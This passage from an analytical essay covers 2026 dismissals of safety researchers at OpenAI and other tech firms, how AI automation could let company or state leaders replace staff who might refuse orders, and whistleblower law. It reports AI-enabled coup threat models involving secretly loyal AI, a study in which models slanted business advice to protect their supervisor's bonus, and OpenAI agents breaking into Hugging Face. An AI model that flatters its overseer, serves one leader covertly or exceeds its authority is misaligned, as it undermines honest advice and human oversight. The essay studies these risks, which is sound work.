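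OpenAI may have legitimate reasons for saying so little. Describing the information would spread it further, and publicly accusing former employees can lead to lawsuits. But a company with a weak case would also keep quiet. Because the researchers' messages disappeared, OpenAI cannot recover them, and the researchers cannot use them to show that they revealed nothing.

OpenAI's rivals guard the same kind of secret, which supports its case. When Anthropic offered METR's staff nearly the same access as its own employees, it still excluded model architectures because it thought they were especially likely to leak. So OpenAI could have worried about conversations on model architectures without disliking safety research.

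OpenAI also endorsed much of what the three had been asking for, which would be strange if it had dismissed them for their opinions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report from the public broadcaster NPR, quotes an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter and denied that OpenAI dismisses people for raising concerns. OpenAI says it shared the memo with staff the day before the letter became public, so the memo was not a reply to press coverage of the letter. But the press had been covering the dismissals for almost a week, and agreeing with recommendations commits a company to very little.

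The researchers' case is stronger on fairness. If Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and OpenAI had chosen Korbak to deal with METR, then the company dismissed two people partly for contacts it had approved. It could still object to how they communicated, but an employer worried about an unapproved app can tell its staff to stop using it, and OpenAI says it tolerates good-faith mistakes.

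### What would settle it

The fact that all three worked on safety is very little evidence about OpenAI's motive. If one employee in twenty worked on safety, the chance that three people picked at random would all be safety staff is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000, but OpenAI did not pick at random. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and the employees who talk to outside safety researchers are mostly safety staff, so an honest inquiry would also have led mostly to them.

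How OpenAI treated other employees would be much better evidence. The investigators interviewed people besides these three. If they found that a product engineer had sent disappearing messages to an outsider about an equally sensitive project and only received a warning, it would be hard to believe that the company was simply enforcing a rule. If OpenAI had already dismissed people with no known views on safety for the same conduct, the researchers' explanation would look weak. The wording and date of the policies would also matter, as would any sign that someone wanted to remove the three before the leak, but none of this evidence is public.

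A third possibility is that the investigation was badly done. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni saying that part of him wishes it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. People who have spent weeks looking for a leaker, and have just found a microphone in the boardroom, could easily misread an ordinary privacy setting. On what is known so far, this explanation is at least as plausible as a deliberate attempt to remove critics.

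Nearly 400 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so three dismissals also do not amount to a purge of OpenAI's dissenters. They could still make the others more careful. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next, "without being told why".

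That would be a chilling effect like the one Jahoda and Cook found among federal employees in 1952, but the evidence is weaker because it comes second-hand from people who are angry with the company and are likely to hear most from colleagues who sympathise with them. OpenAI replies that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. The number of concerns employees raised internally before and after October would be better evidence than either statement, although a drop could also mean that employees had fewer concerns.

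Vague reasons for a dismissal probably frighten people more than precise ones. If OpenAI had said it dismissed Korbak for sending a particular document to a particular person, his colleagues would know what to avoid. Since they don't, a cautious employee might avoid talking to outsiders at all. This could happen even if OpenAI dismissed all three for good reasons.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November. By late November, neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the researchers seems to have become public.

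The lawmakers' letter also mentions two OpenAI employees who had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly. It would be useful to know whether the two still work there and how their careers have gone, because they had annoyed the leadership but were not suspected of leaking.

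Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. However, thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three former employees think the access falls well short of what Altman promised in September.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

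Two years earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. In 2023 he had written an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which warned that China could infiltrate the company. He had given it to some board members later that year, after an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details of its GPT-4 model. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

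In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him the memo was a major reason for dismissing him instead of giving him a warning. He also said a company lawyer had asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Sam Altman. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure. The blogger thezvi repeats the account in *OpenAI #8* but warns that it is Aschenbrenner's version.

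If the lawyer did ask those questions, they would be better evidence of loyalty screening than anything publicly known about the 2026 dismissals. An investigator looking for the source of a leak needs to know what a person sent and to whom, but hardly needs to know whether he supported the chief executive in a dispute with the board. The lawyer's notes and the document could show who was right, but neither is public.

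It is also odd that a man who complained about weak security was himself investigated over security. He could have been right about China and still careless with a document. But he had taken his complaint past his managers to the board, whose job was to supervise them. Leaders who wanted personal loyalty would resent that, though the memo should have been welcome if they only wanted to keep the company's secrets.

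### Google's dismissals over Project Nimbus

Google's dismissals in April 2024 followed a protest and had little to do with secrets. Employees occupied company offices in New York and California for several hours, including the office of the head of Google's cloud business. They objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, for a total of about 50, according to the protest group.

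Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in disruptive activity, but the protesters said some had only stood nearby or talked to those involved. Most employers would dismiss staff who took over an executive's office, whatever the cause, so the dismissals of the people inside are weak evidence of loyalty screening. But if Google also dismissed bystanders who shared the protesters' opinion and had broken no rule, it was screening for opinion. The protesters broadcast part of the sit-in, but Google's case against each individual is not public.

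Google gave way to the petition against Project Maven in 2018. After the 2024 dismissals, several hundred employees still signed a letter opposing the company's 2026 deal with the Pentagon, but they did not hold a sit-in. Granovetter's model would predict this if Google had removed the people who needed the fewest others to join before they would protest, and had shown the rest that a sit-in could get them fired. But there had been other layoffs in the meantime, and many employees may have thought a letter more sensible.

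### Twitter's ultimatum

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, when it had about 7,500 employees, and dismissed roughly half of them within days. That November, he was almost completely open about what he was selecting for in staff. The company soon had to ask some of the dismissed employees to come back, apparently because it had misjudged who was needed.

In mid-November Twitter dismissed about 20 more employees who had criticised Musk, mostly in the company's internal chat. Then on 16 November Musk told the remaining staff that work would now be "extremely hardcore". They had until 5 p.m. the next day to click a link and accept. Anyone who didn't would leave with three months' pay.

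The ultimatum, whose text is public, had no security purpose. It called for long hours and intensity and did not mention obedience, so taken alone it was a test of commitment to the job. Together with the dismissals of critics, it looks much more like loyalty screening. That reading would be weaker if Musk kept critics who worked hard, or if the 20 had broken a rule that the company also enforced against people who praised him. Their dismissal messages reportedly cited company policy with little explanation.

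Most loyalty screens require a leader to guess who will resist. Musk cleverly avoided this by making each employee decide whether to stay and counting silence as a resignation, but his method was much less effective at identifying enthusiasts. An engineer with another offer could take the severance and leave, but one on a work visa would have had about 60 days to find a new sponsor, so she might click the link to stay however much she disliked him, as Zakharov's model would predict.

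Hundreds of employees refused, more than many managers had expected. For a few days some of them thought the service would collapse. It had several outages that winter, at least one after a mistake by a single engineer, but it did not collapse, and most users could post and read nearly all the time. In April 2023 Musk told the BBC that about 1,500 people were left, roughly a fifth of the original staff.

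So even a near-mass resignation gave Twitter's staff less power than they might have hoped. But Twitter was a finished product, running on code its former employees had already written, so it is a poor guide to how an AI company would manage if it lost four-fifths of its staff while training a new model.

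## How these tools could reshape an AI project's workforce

Twitter could keep running after losing four-fifths of its staff because it had a finished product. An AI developer that lost the same share while training a new model would probably have to stop, unless AI could do their work. If it could, the leadership could keep only a small group chosen for loyalty.

### Why leaders might stop needing people

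Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the best-known version of this argument in their Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups*. Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. A workforce of AI systems that obeyed one person would remove that need. Strikes would lose much of their force because AI could replace the strikers, and the new ruler could later replace even his own supporters.

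In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes soldiers in Ghana who took power and then gave it back, because so many people were unhappy with how they governed and the country could not function well without those people. He suggests that sufficiently powerful AI might have let the soldiers replace them. Leaders also have to justify their actions to human supporters, whereas AI systems might follow instructions with "far fewer qualms". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about war: soldiers can refuse unethical orders, feel sympathy for civilians or get tired, and full automation would remove all three restraints.

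Forethought expects staff at an AI developer to lose influence in two ways. As models become more dangerous, the company will probably restrict who can use them, while the chief executive may insist on unlimited access for himself, citing productivity or legal risk. Then, once AI can do the research, the company may no longer need most of its researchers. Leaders could also train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, and outsiders might be unable to detect it.

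In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would reduce productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical orders that the engineers might have refused, even if nobody was planning a coup.

The full argument depends on AI that is better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design and political strategy. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". Much less capable AI would still let a developer's leaders manage with far fewer staff if it could do most of the company's own research, whatever they intended to do with the results.

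### How the change could pass unnoticed

A developer might restrict access to a new model after a theft, merge two teams, and, because AI agents have become cheaper, stop replacing people who leave. Each decision has an ordinary reason, which may well be the true one, and different managers might make them in different years. An employee who objected would seem to be arguing against security or for waste, and staff might never see a single decision that looked worth resigning over.

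The people who left would disproportionately be those willing to refuse orders. Suppose that 30 of a company's 840 employees would refuse a certain order, and that 30% of them leave each year, compared with 15% of their colleagues. If the company hires nobody, about 508 people remain after three years, of whom about ten would refuse. Their share of the staff would fall from 3.6% to 2.0% without the leadership dismissing anyone or asking about anyone's opinions.

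However, this is a slow way to shrink a company. At 15% a year, going from 840 people to 50 would take about 17 years. Leaders who wanted to move faster would need layoffs, which are much harder to hide.

The order in which a developer automated jobs might give outsiders a limited clue to its motives. A company that only wanted to save money would automate whatever AI did best and most cheaply. If it replaced the people who check its models for safety but kept paying people to do routine coding, cost would be a poor explanation. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, AI agents at OpenAI already work largely on coding, evaluating models, fixing research infrastructure and monitoring training runs. Evaluation and monitoring are among the jobs in which a person is most likely to notice that something is wrong with a model, but a developer could have honest reasons to automate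 them early.

### Fifty people instead of 840

In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 staff, a loyalty screen left 840 people, of whom 30 would resist a certain order. Each resister had a 5% chance of leaking it. The screen reduced the chance of at least one leak only from 99% to 79%.

Now suppose that AI can do most of the work, so the leadership needs only 50 people and draws them at random from the 840. The chance that any one of them is a resister who leaks is 30/840 × 0.05, or about 0.18%. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

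1 − (1 − 0.0018)^50 ≈ 9%

The table separates the effect of the screen from the effect of having fewer people.

| Who knows about the order | Resisters, on average | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 staff, with no screen | 100 | 99% |
| The 840 left after the screen | 30 | 79% |
| 50 people drawn from the original 1,000 | 5 | 22% |
| 50 people drawn from the 840 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10 people drawn from the 840 | 0.4 | 2% |

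A smaller workforce reduces the risk of staff resistance far more than loyalty screening does. A leader could always tell only 50 people about an order, but if the work needed hundreds, the others would see parts of it and might work out its purpose. If AI did those parts, no staff outside the 50 would see them.

The 9% figure depends heavily on each resister's chance of leaking. A resister in a team of 50 would probably see more of the project than one in a team of 840, and might feel that nobody else was going to act. If that raised each resister's chance of leaking from 5% to 20%, the chance of a leak would be about 30%. But a resister in the smaller team would also be easier to identify, and might be less likely to leak out of fear of being caught.

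The company would also have 950 former employees. If each had a one in a thousand chance of revealing something damaging, the chance that at least one did would be about 61%. Those who left before the order could not reveal it, but they could tell a journalist that the company had got rid of almost everyone.

The earlier example assumed that a strike needed 5% of the staff, which would be three people in a staff of 50. A random group of that size has about a one in four chance of containing three resisters. Their refusal would matter only if AI could not take over their work. In that case, three people might be able to stop the whole project, because each would be responsible for much more of it than an engineer is today.

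### What AI does to the price of loyalty

AI could make up for some of the ability that leaders sacrifice when they choose staff for loyalty. In the earlier worked example, a chief executive expected to gain 63 from an able deputy, who had a 90% chance of success and a 70% chance of staying loyal. He expected 57 from a loyal deputy, who had a 60% chance of success and a 95% chance of staying loyal. If AI cut each deputy's chance of failure by a fifth, he would expect 64.4 from the able deputy and 64.6 from the loyal one. If it cut them by half, the loyal deputy would be clearly better, with an expected gain of 76 compared with 66.5 from the able one.

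The same reasoning makes what happened to German science after 1933 less of a deterrent to purges. Göttingen could not replace its dismissed mathematicians for decades, but an AI developer might replace a dismissed researcher with more computing power.

However, AI that does routine work can also make good judgement more valuable. Imagine that an excellent researcher chooses a useful experiment half the time, and a mediocre one a fifth of the time. If each can run ten experiments a month, the excellent researcher gets three more useful results. If AI agents let each run 1,000, she gets 300 more. A company that chose the mediocre researcher for his loyalty would then lose many more useful results than it did before.

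Choosing staff for loyalty over skill could do more harm to a project's work for a while, as AI takes over the coding and routine experiments and leaves people to choose which experiments to run. That harm could lessen only when AI can make those choices too. A leader who selected for loyalty before then would have a mediocre team when judgement mattered most.

### How much research AI does now

In September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

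OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. eWeek reports that over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure leaves out failed tasks, so it probably understates how often the agents needed help. High-level planning was also a small part of their work. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, but OpenAI had also given them much more computing power, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from agents.

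OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less human input. OpenAI's own post says the system would work under human supervision, which could mean supervision by a thousand researchers or by five. The number of supervisors matters more for staff resistance than how capable the system is.

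Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "led" under human supervision. In September 2026 it said that this share was 26% in August, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution. The upward trend is more credible because it fits other evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which AI systems receive the code and data behind a published paper and have to reproduce its results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to study, but these abilities are changing so quickly that a conclusion based on the 2026 figures could be wrong within a year.

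None of these figures is close to what the 50-person example requires. For 50 people to produce what 840 did without working faster themselves, AI would have to do about 94% of the work. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, AI can multiply a company's output by ten at most, however fast it does the rest. This limit is known as Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code has become the company's bottleneck.

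According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is heading toward a future in which people still choose the direction but 100 of them could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. At a ratio of 100 to one, eight or nine people could replace the 840. The forecast comes from a company that sells the technology, and Anthropic also describes a less likely future in which progress slows.

In the meantime, automation may give some employees more power. If human review limits how much code a company can use, a handful of reviewers could hold up work that once took hundreds of engineers by refusing to approve the code. They would lose that power once AI could do the reviewing too. Employees who waited for clearer proof of their leaders' intentions before refusing might by then be unable to hold up the work.

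### Whether AI systems favour the person they report to

A leader who expected staff to refuse orders would gain from replacing them with AI systems only if those systems were more obedient. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested for a mild form of this obedience by checking whether a model's business advice depends on whom it reports to.

The researchers gave eight models, each from a different developer, documents about a fictional company. Its chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was about to miss this target by $30,000 in half the trials and beat it by $40,000 in the other half. Each model recommended how much to spend on a research programme, a marketing campaign or new equipment. Cutting research or marketing would raise operating income immediately and could save the bonus, but cutting equipment would not affect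 operating income. The researchers told the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and always asked for objective advice.

Across 5,757 trials, models recommended larger cuts to research and marketing when the bonus was in danger. The cut grew by 8.1 percentage points of the budget if the model reported to the chief executive, 4.3 points if it reported to the auditor and 3.5 points if it reported to the board. The threat to the bonus did not affect the equipment decision, so the models were not simply becoming more cautious because the company was short of money.

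The 3.8-point gap between the chief executive and auditor trials is the best estimate of how much the reporting relationship mattered. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6.5% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. The result meets that standard if the chief executive trials are compared with the auditor and board trials combined. A follow-up by So and Imas provides stronger evidence that the models favoured their own supervisor. It tested four models that all reported to the chief executive and changed only who would receive the bonus. The models' cuts grew by 12.2 points when the bonus was for their supervisor and by 4.2 points when it was for another executive.

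Five of the eight models clearly recommended larger cuts when their supervisor's bonus was at stake, but So and Imas chose the models partly to include both some they expected to respond and some they did not, so this proportion is not an estimate for AI systems in general. Several of the models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini, were also small or old, and much weaker than those developers were using for research by then.

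Telling the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not affect their advice reduced the effect from 9.7 to 1.9 points. A vaguer reminder to consider everyone with a stake in the company made little difference. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the instructions, which the leadership of an AI developer may control.

The study did not test people, and a human finance manager who reported to the same chief executive might well have favoured him more. The bias was also small, and it affected advice about a lawful decision. A model that slants its advice to protect a bonus might still refuse to help with a crime, as would many employees who flatter their managers. But the result suggests that an executive could get a little loyalty from some AI systems just by having them report to him, which is easier than finding loyal people.

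### Objections to the argument

Rivals could hire dismissed staff and would learn a lot from them. This is a serious obstacle to purges as long as AI research depends on people, but it becomes less serious as automation spreads, because rivals with similar AI would need fewer researchers too. Researchers would then have worse options elsewhere, so automation could make them more obedient before it makes them unnecessary. In the earlier example based on Zakharov's model, an act of loyalty was worth only 0.2 to a subordinate who could expect 8 after the leader's fall. For someone who could expect only 3, the same act would be worth 0.7, which is more than the 0.5 they would give up to perform it.

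Rivals would still help in other ways. Davidson thinks having two separate developers would provide much of the protection of having more, because each could check the other's AI systems. These checks would reduce the advantage of any one company's leaders even if neither company employed many people.

Outsiders would probably notice if hundreds of people left a major AI company. Davidson points out that the staff of these companies are part of the wider society and talk about anything remarkable. But outsiders might not know why people had left. They could not tell from the mass departures from the US government in 2025, for example, whether the administration was selecting for loyalty. If companies everywhere were replacing staff with AI, one more round of layoffs would be even harder to interpret.

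A leader also can't reliably tell who is loyal. Even after the screen in the example, a random group of 50 has about an 85% chance of containing at least one resister. The leader would have an even chance of avoiding them all only if resisters made up no more than about 1.4% of the people he chose from. A group of ten drawn from the staff in the example would include no resister about 70% of the time, but a resister in a group that small would probably know everything.

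People who really are loyal can change their minds. Saddam Hussein was a trusted colleague of President al-Bakr before forcing him out. A few people who controlled the most capable AI in the world would be more dangerous to their leader than a thousand ordinary engineers. If Forethought is right that AI could eventually replace even a leader's closest allies, these people would also have reason to worry that they were helping to build their own replacement, and the leader could not easily convince them that he would keep them on. Some might turn against him while he still needed them, though others might not look that far ahead or might trust him anyway.

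The AI systems might refuse as well. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, observes that most AI systems designed to cooperate with people are still "rigidly obedient", and argues that they should be able to disobey when obeying would be unsafe or counterproductive. Forethought wants developers to train AI to follow the law, refuse to help with a coup, and alert independent people if anyone asks for such help. A leader who replaced staff with systems like these might face as much resistance as before.

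AI systems would resist differently from people, though. Engineers vary in how many colleagues must refuse an order before they join in, while copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way. They might all refuse, which would be an extremely effective strike, or they might all comply, with no early objector to encourage the rest. Leaders could test a model's response before depending on it and retrain the model if it refused. For now they would need engineers to do the retraining, and those engineers could refuse.

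An obedient AI is also not necessarily reliable. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody at the company is known to have wanted them to. A leader who replaced his staff with similar systems would no longer have employees who might refuse an order, but the systems might do something he never asked for. Davidson agrees that giving power to AI known to be unreliable would be unwise, but he worries that a leader could mistakenly believe his AI was under control.

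Unreliable AI and good jobs at rival companies are the most convincing of these obstacles today. Both could matter less as AI improves, so they are a poor basis for long-term confidence.

### A private company and a classified state project

Loyalty screening would probably be easier in a classified state project than at a private company. The project's leaders could use security clearances to decide who worked on it, and keeping the staff small would look like a normal secrecy measure. Someone who quit might find no other employer doing comparable work and could be prosecuted for describing what they had seen.

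If the state project were the only one of its kind, there would also be no competitors to hire its former staff or check its models. Forethought warns that outside auditors would probably know much less about the technology than the project's staff, and that the project would have less reason to share its best systems. But a single project might reduce the pressure to race and make model weights harder to steal.

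A private chief executive normally controls his company's best models already, while a president would have to intervene to get exclusive access to them. The executive may also be able to reorganise his staff faster than a government department could. Davidson sees arguments both ways on which of the two is more likely to seize power. A company's leaders would face a higher technical hurdle because they would have to hide their AI systems' loyalty from everyone else, while a president could act openly and claim a legitimate reason at each step.

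But state employees may be harder to win over than private ones. Davidson describes American military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law and loyal to the Constitution, which they swear to support, whereas an AI company's staff take no similar oath. That loyalty protects the public only while people do the work, so automation could remove a larger safeguard from the state than from the company.

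Davidson thinks a carefully designed state project could be safer than the situation when he spoke, in which little restrained the companies or a president who demanded AI without safeguards. He would still prefer several regulated private projects.

A private company that did most of its work under government secrecy could combine both sets of risks. Its researchers would have few other places to work, its chief executive would control the models, and officials could influence who was allowed to work on them. The company's leaders and the government might restrain each other, but if they wanted the same thing, staff who objected would have to resist both.

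## Legal and outside limits on vetting and dismissal

In the United States, whether a court would restore a job or access lost for disloyalty depends heavily on which tool the leadership used. The law gives some protection against dismissal, much less against losing a clearance, and almost none against a hiring filter or a limit on which files an employee can open.

### Hiring

American law has no general rule against private employers hiring only people who agree with their leaders. Employers may not reject applicants because of their race, sex, religion or certain other characteristics, and a few places, such as Washington, D.C., also prohibit rejecting them for their party membership. But a recruiter can ask an engineer for her opinion of the chief executive and reject her because of it.

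California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, goes a little further. Its Labor Code forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and its courts have read "political" broadly enough to include campaigning for a cause. Its rules against retaliation also cover applicants. A company that rejected everyone who had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to act, might therefore break state law. It would run less legal risk by rejecting people who had criticised its own management. In either case, applicants seldom learn why they were rejected.

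A state project would face a stricter rule when hiring, because the Constitution limits governments, not private companies. In a 1990 case about the governor of Illinois, the Supreme Court ruled that officials could not fill ordinary government jobs according to party support. But the rule concerns politics, so a project leader could still ask candidates how they would respond to an order they disliked.

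### Clearances

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington state that refitted nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking, and he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent agency that hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. The dispute became whether the Board could decide if the Navy was right to deny the clearance.

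In *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. Blackmun (1988) explained for the majority that a clearance decision is a prediction about what somebody might do, and he thought officials with the necessary expertise should make it. According to the Court's official summary, the Board may still check whether there was cause for the denial, whether the agency really denied the clearance, and whether it could have moved the employee to a less sensitive job.

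The Navy and the Board would also have used different tests. The Navy applied Eisenhower's standard, which counts doubts against the applicant, while the Board asks which side has the stronger evidence. The Board might therefore have overturned a refusal that was proper under the Navy's test.

FIRE's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* sets out two federal procedures for removing an employee like Egan. An agency could dismiss him for cause, with an appeal to the Board, or remove him summarily on security grounds, with a hearing inside the agency. The Navy chose the first. White argued in dissent that existing law already protected secrets without denying employees a hearing on the real reasons for their dismissal. After the ruling, an agency could deny someone a clearance and dismiss them for lacking it, without ever having to defend the denial to an outsider.

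The ruling's influence has grown since then. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, points out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended, but executive officials now cite it to claim almost unchecked presidential power over secrets. The blog emptywheel reports that a federal appeals court extended the ruling to two Defense Department employees in posts the government considered sensitive, one of whom worked in a commissary. The full court agreed in 2013. A state AI project that classed ordinary programming jobs as sensitive could probably remove people from them with very little outside review.

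Employees still have some rights within the clearance system. Under a presidential order of 1995, a person who loses a clearance should receive a written explanation, as detailed as security allows, and can appeal to a panel. The agency head appoints the panel, which has at least three members, two of them from outside the security field. Staff of defence contractors can usually get a hearing before an administrative judge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 for an engineer who had lost his clearance on the word of people he could not question. An engineer at a private AI company may therefore get a fuller hearing than a civil servant doing the same work.

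### When officials revoke a clearance in retaliation

In 2012 President Barack Obama barred officials from withdrawing a security clearance to punish a protected disclosure, and Congress did the same in 2014. The disclosure can concern a broken law, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The employee must make it to an approved recipient, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and not to a journalist.

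She can appeal within her agency and then to a panel of inspectors general. The agency wins if it shows that it would probably have acted the same way without her disclosure, and the reviewers must give "utmost deference" to its view of the security threat. The 2014 law gives her no right to go to court. The law would help most when an official has left evidence of his motive.

Courts have sometimes intervened when a leader skipped the normal procedure. In December 2025, a federal trial judge blocked President Trump's revocation of a security clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, because it was probably retaliatory. The judge left agencies free to revoke the clearance for other reasons through their ordinary process. Courts can therefore stop a president who names his critics in a public order more easily than an official who opens a routine review of each critic.

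### Access limits

Restricting access to files and projects carries less legal risk for a company's leadership than any of the other tools. Hardly any law governs which files an employer lets its staff open. A researcher who loses access to a project keeps her salary, so she can show a court little financial loss. Laws against retaliation can apply if the change seriously harms her career, but the company can reply that it limited access for everyone's security, as OpenAI and others have good reason to do.

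### Dismissal

Most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. This generally includes disliking an employee's opinion of the chief executive.

A California employer cannot punish an employee for telling the authorities, or a manager who can investigate, about something she reasonably believes to be a breach of the law. If she shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The state's ban on political coercion would also make it risky to dismiss someone for signing a public letter to the government. Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, but it excludes managers and often does not cover a protest about what the company sells.

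California also protects employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. This is the closest the law comes to protecting staff resistance directly, but the courts have required that the act would actually have been illegal. A reasonable belief that an order is illegal is enough to protect an engineer who reports it, but not one who refuses it. An engineer may have only an hour to judge whether an order is legal, even when lawyers would disagree about it for months.

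A company can use money to silence employees whom the law protects. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. They also cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. They point out that almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation, and that her former colleagues know this.

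### Laws written for AI companies

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53, whose protections took effect in January 2026, partly fills that gap. Developers of the largest models may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The biggest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

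The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A training engineer who came across such a risk would have to rely on the general rules. A "catastrophic risk" must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk from a model that a chief executive had trained to be secretly loyal to him might not fit the definition, since the model would be under his control.

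The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees of AI companies, as well as independent contractors. It would protect them when they report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced.

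Federal politicians could also weaken the state rules. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes an order from Trump telling agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, though a president cannot repeal a state law by himself. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a more serious threat, a House draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November one of the draft's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, was reworking a related bill to override only weaker state laws.

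Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive is broader than SB 53. It covers contractors and job applicants, and sometimes people who go to the press after the authorities have failed to act. Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and was then treated badly, the employer must prove that it had another reason. But the directive does not cover classified information, and an engineer employed in San Francisco probably could not use it to challenge her dismissal there.

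### Evaluators inside the companies

All these laws depend on an employee who is willing to complain. An outsider who is already inside the company might notice a problem even if no employee complains, and in 2026 AI companies began to let a few outsiders in.

AI developers had given outsiders little access. METR's (2026) account of its June tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the account before publication. That summer, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks, with an escort and on devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI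 Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) sets out the terms for one of them, Apollo Research.

| | OpenAI pilot with METR and Redwood | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Code, training data and logs, for agreed models, periods and questions |
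| Main limits | Supervised visits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only approved staff; OpenAI may withhold material for security, commercial or technical reasons |
| Publication | A broad summary; evaluators could not reveal what OpenAI had redacted | No veto; METR can publicly dispute narrow redactions | Apollo's own conclusions, though OpenAI can keep the evidence back |

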